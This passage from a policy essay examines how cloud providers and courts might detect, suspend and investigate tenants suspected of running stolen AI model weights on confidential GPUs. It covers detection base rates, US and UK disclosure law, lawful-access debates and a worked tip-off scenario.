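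That is impressive for a method that never sees the model, but the method would be difficult to use against a thief. The classifier chooses among models it was trained on, so the developer of the stolen model would have to supply recordings of that model running. The thief may also use different software or store the weights with fewer bits, either of which could change the pattern. The researchers attribute the method's success on the second cloud to the structure of the models, but a legally fine-tuned version of an open-weight model would have the same structure as the original. Two models that different developers trained from one published design would also share a structure.

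More detailed measurements might do better. Rahman and Tajdari cite a system called WAVE, which distinguishes families of inference workload with 87–93% accuracy. However, WAVE uses performance counters that confidential mode turns off, and it makes the program at least 13 times slower. Gargiulo and Kulp cite laboratory work that recovered a model's architecture, and in some cases its weights, from physical signals such as magnetic fields. Anyone who could do that to a frontier model on a rented server would have broken the protection itself, which would also put honest tenants at risk.

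| What the provider wants to know | Evidence available | Use in finding a stolen model |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tenant training a model? | Good, if the readings are genuine | Little, unless the thief trains it further |
| How large is the model? | GPU count, initial download, power patterns | Excludes tenants with small models |
| Is it a particular known model? | 72% accuracy on a different cloud's machines | Some, if the developer supplies recordings |
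| Are these the stolen weights, or other weights in the same design? | No usable reading | None |

If the two tenants' models shared a design, only the answer to the last question would settle the matter. If the stolen model had an unusual design, recordings from its developer might give the provider reason for suspicion, but the provider would still need evidence about the weights, such as the result of a fingerprint check inside the TEE.

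### How many alarms would be right

Even a detector with good error rates produces mostly false alarms when offenders are rare. Suppose 10 of a provider's 10,000 tenants run stolen models, and a detector identifies them as accurately as the telemetry study's classifier identifies training. No such detector exists, so these error rates are only illustrative.

offenders flagged = 10 × 98.9% ≈ 10

honest tenants flagged = 9,990 × 3.06% ≈ 306

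share of flags that are right = 10 ÷ 316 ≈ 3%

In the example, the detector finds nearly every offender, but about 97 of every 100 tenants it flags are innocent. In the telemetry study, 97.4% of flags were correct, mainly because more than 60% of the runs were training. For half the flags in the example to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, roughly a thirtieth of the measured rate.

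Continuous monitoring could produce more false alarms, because the study's error rates are for 30-second windows and a rental may last for months. If errors in different windows were independent and the provider flagged a tenant after a single alarm, it would flag more than 95% of honest tenants within 50 minutes. A provider would need to combine results from many windows before flagging anyone. That would remove occasional mistakes, but it would not help an honest tenant whose normal work the classifier always misclassifies.

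Rahman and Tajdari point out that a provider can raise the classifier's threshold to avoid flagging legitimate customers. The provider would then miss more offenders, and if only 10 of its 10,000 tenants are offenders, it could easily miss most of those who take precautions.

Customer checks are a better way to improve the odds. Suppose the provider first selects the tenants who rent enough confidential GPUs for a frontier model and can't properly explain their ownership or what they need the machines for. If this leaves 200 tenants, including 8 of the 10 offenders, the same detector would flag all 8 and about 6 honest tenants. More than half the flags would be right. The provider could reasonably ask the flagged tenants for proof of what they are running, but it would still have no basis for treating any one of them as a thief.

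## Suspending a tenant, ordering disclosure and building in access for authorities

A provider that suspects a tenant can stop the tenant's work within minutes, but it can't see what the tenant was running. Switching the machine off also erases the only readable copy of the model within the provider's reach. A court can order the provider to hand over its records and files, but not a key it never held. Governments have faced the same problem with encrypted messages and backups, and some have responded by telling companies to keep a means of access for authorities.

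### What suspension achieves and destroys

NVIDIA writes that the operator can delete a program running in a confidential container, stop the machine from accepting new work, or block its network connection. With a confidential virtual machine, the provider can also pause the session. These measures affect the evidence quite differently.

| Measure | Effect on the tenant | Evidence lost |
|---|---|---|
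| Refuse new launches | The current session continues, but the tenant can't expand or restart | None |
| Pause the virtual machine | Work stops | None at first, because the model stays in memory |
| Cut the network | Nobody outside can use the model | Possibly some, if the tenant's program reacts by erasing data |
| Switch off or reset | Work stops for good | Readable weights, prompts and session keys |

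A provider that wants to keep its options open should pause the machine before cutting the network, since a paused program can't react. Investigators would still need the tenant to open the machine before they could read anything. It is also unclear how long a paused GPU session would last. Pausing may mainly benefit an honest tenant, who can resume from the same point if the suspicion is wrong.

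After any of these measures, the provider still has its own records, including payment details and any traffic and power readings it has kept. It may also have the image that the virtual machine started from, which is often unencrypted. The most valuable item left is the encrypted weights file, if the tenant stored it with the provider, because anyone who later obtains the key can open it. The tenant could delete that file remotely, so a provider should block deletion when it suspends the account.

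The provider usually can't access the audit log of decryption key releases. In NVIDIA's scheme, the body that releases the keys also keeps the log, and a thief would run that service themselves.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that providers could restrict their own operators' access to the control plane, the administrative interfaces for shutting down, copying or reconfiguring services. This is a sensible defence against a rogue employee, but a provider that adopts it still needs a few named people who can suspend a tenant at any hour.

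### A state customer that Microsoft cut off

Microsoft has already suspended services to a state customer without looking at the customer's data. On 6 August 2025, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the company had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. He wrote that the review had relied on Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and messages, and had not accessed customer content. The records included evidence of the customer's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands.

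Smith also acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. Microsoft based its decision on an outside tip and ordinary business records, neither of which confidential mode would have hidden. It said only that its evidence supported "elements of" the report. That was enough to enforce its terms of service, but a criminal court would expect more.

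The case also shows how little a suspension may achieve. Berger (2025) writes in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* that Israeli military officials told the press the unit had expected the move and had backed up its data beforehand. SiliconANGLE (2025) relayed a report that the unit planned to move some databases to Amazon's cloud. The unit reportedly had 11,500 terabytes to move, while a model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up one terabyte. A thief would surely have kept another copy of the model. Suspension therefore interrupts an operation and makes it more expensive, but doesn't recover the model.

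Berger asks whether a private company should make such decisions alone, and recommends publishing clear policies on what customers may not do. The same advice applies to stolen weights, because a provider whose contract states its conditions can act on a breach without judging whether a theft took place.

### What a US order to the provider produces

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act governs what investigators can demand from companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public. A company that rents out GPUs should normally count as one. The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* sets different requirements for different kinds of information.

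| What investigators want | What they need | What the provider can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment source, session times, network addresses | A subpoena | All of it, if the provider recorded it |
| Other customer records, such as detailed usage logs | A court order based on "specific and articulable facts" | Whatever it kept |
| Stored files, without notice to the tenant | A warrant | The encrypted weights file, and perhaps a readable starting image |
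| Weights and prompts in protected memory | A warrant | Nothing readable |

Investigators who obtain customer records don't have to tell the customer. Before they have an order, they can require the provider to preserve records and other evidence in its possession for 90 days, and can renew the request for another 90. It is unclear whether that duty would include keeping a confidential machine paused, which would prevent expensive GPUs from being used for other work.

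A warrant for the weights would have little effect because only the tenant has the key. The CLOUD Act of 2018, which clarified the rules on data stored abroad, created no new power to make companies decrypt data, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019). An older law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, requires telephone companies to make wiretaps possible. But according to the text on govinfo, a carrier need not decrypt a customer's messages unless it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. The law also exempts "information services", which probably include GPU clouds.

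### Ordering the tenant, the key service or the chip maker

British law gives authorities a specific power to demand keys. The explanatory notes to the *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000* describe notices that require a person to disclose protected information in intelligible form, if authorities have lawfully obtained that information or are likely to. Investigators could therefore get the encrypted weights file from the provider, then serve a notice on whoever they believe has the key. The Act requires the demand to be proportionate, and investigators must have no other reasonably practicable way to read the file.

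A notice served on the provider would achieve little, because a provider that can't open the file has to surrender only the keys it has. Serving the tenant makes more sense. Someone who knowingly refuses can go to prison for up to two years, or five in a national security case. But a front company's local director may never have seen the key. If the director produces enough evidence to raise that possibility, the *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000* requires the prosecution to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The officials who have the key are presumably in their own country, where a British notice can't reach them.

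The key service is a better target if a commercial company runs it. That company would have a log of which machines received the key and when, and might also be able to hand over the key. But Bartock and colleagues describe the model's key as accessible only to the organisation deploying the model, and a state deploying one would have good reason to keep it that way.

NVIDIA has no copy of the session keys, because the tenant's driver and the GPU create them together, but a court could conceivably order the company to write firmware that exposes a tenant's memory. The FBI sought similar help from Apple in 2016 to unlock a gunman's iPhone, but dropped the case after finding another way in, so there was no binding ruling. New firmware would not expose a session already in progress, because the hardware prevents firmware changes until the next reset. If NVIDIA signed such firmware and vouched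 for it, every honest tenant would have reason to doubt the company's later attestations.

### When the host country will not cooperate

If the provider is an American company, US investigators may not need the host country's help. The U.S. Code's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records* covers data in a provider's "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is located. If disclosure would conflict with another country's law, the provider can in some cases ask a US court to cancel or narrow the order. The court weighs factors such as the importance of the evidence and the penalties the provider would face abroad.

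US investigators have more difficulty getting evidence from a foreign provider with few links to the United States. The U.S. Department of Justice says that US courts must have jurisdiction over the company, which depends on how far it has directed its business towards the country. Without jurisdiction, investigators normally send a request under a mutual legal assistance treaty, and the other country's authorities collect the evidence under their own law. *United States and United Kingdom Sign the First Bilateral Agreement* cites 2017 research that put the average time for a successful request at ten months. When a foreign government asks the United States for evidence, two 90-day preservation periods would run out well before an average request was complete.

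The CLOUD Act allows a faster route between countries that have signed an agreement, as Britain and the United States have. Investigators in one country can send an order directly to a provider in the other if they are investigating serious crime and already have jurisdiction over that provider. Neither an agreement nor a treaty will help if the host country refuses to cooperate.

That leaves economic pressure. The US export rule of November 2026 can also cover chips that have already left the country. Morrison Foerster explains that this holds even if the current holder took no part in the original sale or the chips are now inside a foreign-made server. But a few servers running a stolen model would fall far below the rule's computing threshold. The US government could instead restrict future chip sales to the provider by name. This might persuade a provider that wants to keep growing, but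 it would take months and produce no evidence about the model.

### The case for building in access

An access scheme for confidential GPUs could take two forms. In key escrow, someone other than the tenant holds a copy of the key that protects the tenant's data. In an inspection mode, the chip makes its memory readable when it receives an authorised command. NVIDIA's public descriptions of its confidential GPUs include neither.

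The British dispute with Apple is a current example of this argument. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the government issue a technical capability notice, which requires a company to maintain the ability to assist investigators. A separate warrant then authorises each use. Three judges confirmed on 19 November, in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026), that Apple had received a capability notice. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports a government spokesperson's defence that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home, car or parcels, and "the online world is no different". The spokesperson added that elected governments and judges, not technology companies, should make decisions about public safety.

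The argument for lawful access is somewhat stronger for confidential GPUs. A tenant with dozens of them is usually an organisation, so a search would often be less intrusive than reading a person's private messages. Without a lawful way to inspect the workload, a provider must either tolerate a suspicious tenant or cut it off without knowing what it is running. Most alarms from a broad screening programme would concern innocent customers, whom a reliable inspection could clear.

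Avoiding the scheme would also be harder than with messaging. Somebody who dislikes a messaging company's rules can install different encryption software, but software can't replace a chip's protected memory, and few companies make suitable chips. British intelligence officials argued in 2018 that criminals would not simply switch services when they learned of an access scheme. That argument is less convincing when the target is a state and only one cloud has the scheme, but more convincing if every suitable chip has the same access built in. The state could still run the model at home if it had the machines.

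### Why security researchers object

Researchers have argued against such schemes since the 1990s. The best-known statement of the case is *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by 15 cryptographers and computer scientists including Abelson, Anderson and Bellovin. Modern systems discard keys after use so that somebody who breaks in later can't read old messages, but an access scheme has to keep keys, or another way in, for as long as authorities might want them. It also adds complexity to software that is already difficult to secure, and the stored keys become an attractive target. A company that provides access to one government will also find it hard to refuse others.

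Past attacks on lawful-access systems support the concern about misuse. In 2004 and 2005, intruders used the wiretapping functions of Vodafone's Greek network to listen to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. In 2024, hackers linked to China reportedly reached systems that US telephone companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. These cases don't prove that every access scheme will fail, but they show that capable states look for such openings.

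Companies may also withdraw a product rather than weaken it. Apple stopped offering its strongest iCloud encryption to British users in February 2025, after the notice. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal expects to hold the substantive hearing in the first half of 2027, so the notice's legality remains undecided. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* calls the powers dangerous and disproportionate. Schneier (2026), in *UK Forced to Admit it Served Apple with a Secret Decryption Order*, quotes a commentary noting that the public still doesn't know everything the government wants from Apple. If a cloud provider reacted as Apple did, AI developers would lose confidential GPUs in that country.

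Access demands could slow investigations. Tech Policy Press' *Leverage the CLOUD Act to Protect Encryption* argues that the United States should refuse data-sharing agreements to governments that issue orders undermining encryption. A country refused an agreement would have to go back to slower treaty requests.

Another objection, specific to AI models, is that the access that would let an investigator inspect stolen weights would also let a thief take legitimate ones. RAND's upper security levels call for confidential computing to protect weights from states, but a state that stole a single access key could open many developers' models. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that even the developer might not have direct access to the weights of models with dangerous capabilities, and an inspection mode would undo that protection.

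I think this objection rules out any scheme that can release the weights themselves, because it would expose every developer's model all the time to help with a few investigations.

Authorities could exempt vetted AI developers and keep the inspection mode on everyone else's machines. That would protect the most valuable weights, but hospitals and smaller companies would lose protection, and a state would have a strong reason to hijack an exempt developer's account.

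### Split keys, logged use and one-bit answers

Supporters of access propose several safeguards. One is to divide the key between two organisations, so that neither can use it alone. If each had a 5% chance of losing its half to a thief over ten years, and the two risks were independent, the chance of losing both would be:

5% × 5% = 0.25%

In practice the risks would not be independent, because both organisations might use the same software or face the same intelligence service. Anyone using the key also has to combine the halves. More importantly, splitting a key does not fix flaws in the system it unlocks. The US government tried splitting keys in 1993 with the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption chip, and gave the halves to two agencies. The next year, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could bypass the escrow system without either half. A thief attacking a GPU's inspection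 mode would likewise look for a flaw in the chip.

Another proposal is to log every use in a record that nobody can alter. This would deter officials from misusing the system. It might also reveal a theft, but too late to protect the model, because somebody could copy a 1,000 GB file in less than six minutes at 3 GB per second. The log would also fail if an attacker found a way to open the memory without creating an entry. A compulsory delay and a warning to the developer would help more, although a warning would be awkward if the tenant were the suspect.

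The most promising safeguard is to release only a yes-or-no answer, as in the fingerprint audit that reports "match" or "no match" from inside the TEE. Each answer contains at most one bit, while a trillion 8-bit weights contain eight trillion bits, so even thousands of honest answers would reveal almost nothing about the weights.

The risk is in the program that produces the answer, because it has to read the model. A flaw could let the program leak more than one bit, perhaps through the timing of its replies. Its code would therefore need the same auditing and attestation as any approved image, and a neutral body would have to control the questions as well as the register.

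A checking program is much safer than an access key but less powerful. It must be in place when the machine starts, because authorities can't insert it into a protected session later. It works best as a rental condition for everyone who rents enough confidential GPUs to run a frontier model. A thief could refuse and go elsewhere, but would at least not get to use those machines.

### From a tip-off to suspension

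Suppose a laboratory in California discovers that intruders have copied a 1,000 GB weights file, and traces the transfer to a rented storage account. The laboratory later tells an American cloud provider that the file may be on the provider's confidential machines in Britain. One tenant there, a trading company registered in an uncooperative country, rents three servers with eight B200s each. The provider's contract requires large confidential tenants to show, on request, what model they run.

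| Day | Who decides | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provider's security team | The laboratory's account of the theft, with dates and network addresses | Search its own traffic records |
| 2 | Head of security and a lawyer | One tenant received about 1,000 GB from the storage account just after the theft | Preserve records, block deletion, refuse new launches |
| 3–6 | Prosecutor and US judge | The laboratory's report and the provider's preserved records | Issue a subpoena, then a warrant |
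| 7 | Provider's lawyer | The same traffic records and the tenant's unclear ownership | Give the tenant 48 hours to prove what it runs |
| 9 | A senior executive | No adequate proof | Pause the machines, then cut the network |
| 16 | The same executive, after an independent review | No successful appeal | End the rental and keep the stored file |

The file's size alone would be weak evidence, but the match with the storage account is much stronger. Because the laboratory may be a competitor and could be mistaken, it doesn't take part in the provider's decision or learn the tenant's name.

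The subpoena produces a payment trail that ends at a reseller. The warrant produces the encrypted weights file and the starting image, which contains a common serving program and the address of a key server in the uncooperative country. The investigators know where the key is but can't get it. They may prefer to watch the tenant longer, while the laboratory wants the tenant stopped at once. The provider should delay only if the investigators ask in writing and set an end date.

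On day 8 the tenant replies that it runs Kimi K2, an open-weight model. It could prove this in about half an hour by restarting with an approved program that hashes the weights. A dishonest tenant could load the real Kimi K2 just for the test, so the program should also check that it is decrypting the file the provider preserved on day 2. If the tenant says it has modified the model, an independent auditor could run a fingerprint check on that file instead.

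A fingerprint match would mean far more here than in a general search. Suppose the check recognises every stolen copy and, perhaps optimistically, wrongly flags only 0.4% of other models, and that the earlier evidence makes theft 20% likely. The probability of theft after a match is then:

0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.004) ≈ 98%

If the auditor instead checked tenants at random and one in a thousand had stolen weights, the same match would mean only about a 20% chance of theft.

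In this case the tenant refuses both checks. The provider suspends the tenant for breaking the rental condition but does not accuse it of theft, because it might have an innocent reason to refuse, such as a confidential licence from another developer. The independent reviewer could look at that licence without showing it to the provider. If the licence were genuine, the provider would restore the session and refund the lost time.

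The prosecutor still can't show a court that the file contains the laboratory's weights. British police could demand the key if someone who has it came under their jurisdiction, so the file is worth keeping after the rental ends. The provider should also ask its lawyers what it may tell other cloud companies, because the tenant probably has another copy of the file and could try to rent from one of them the same day.
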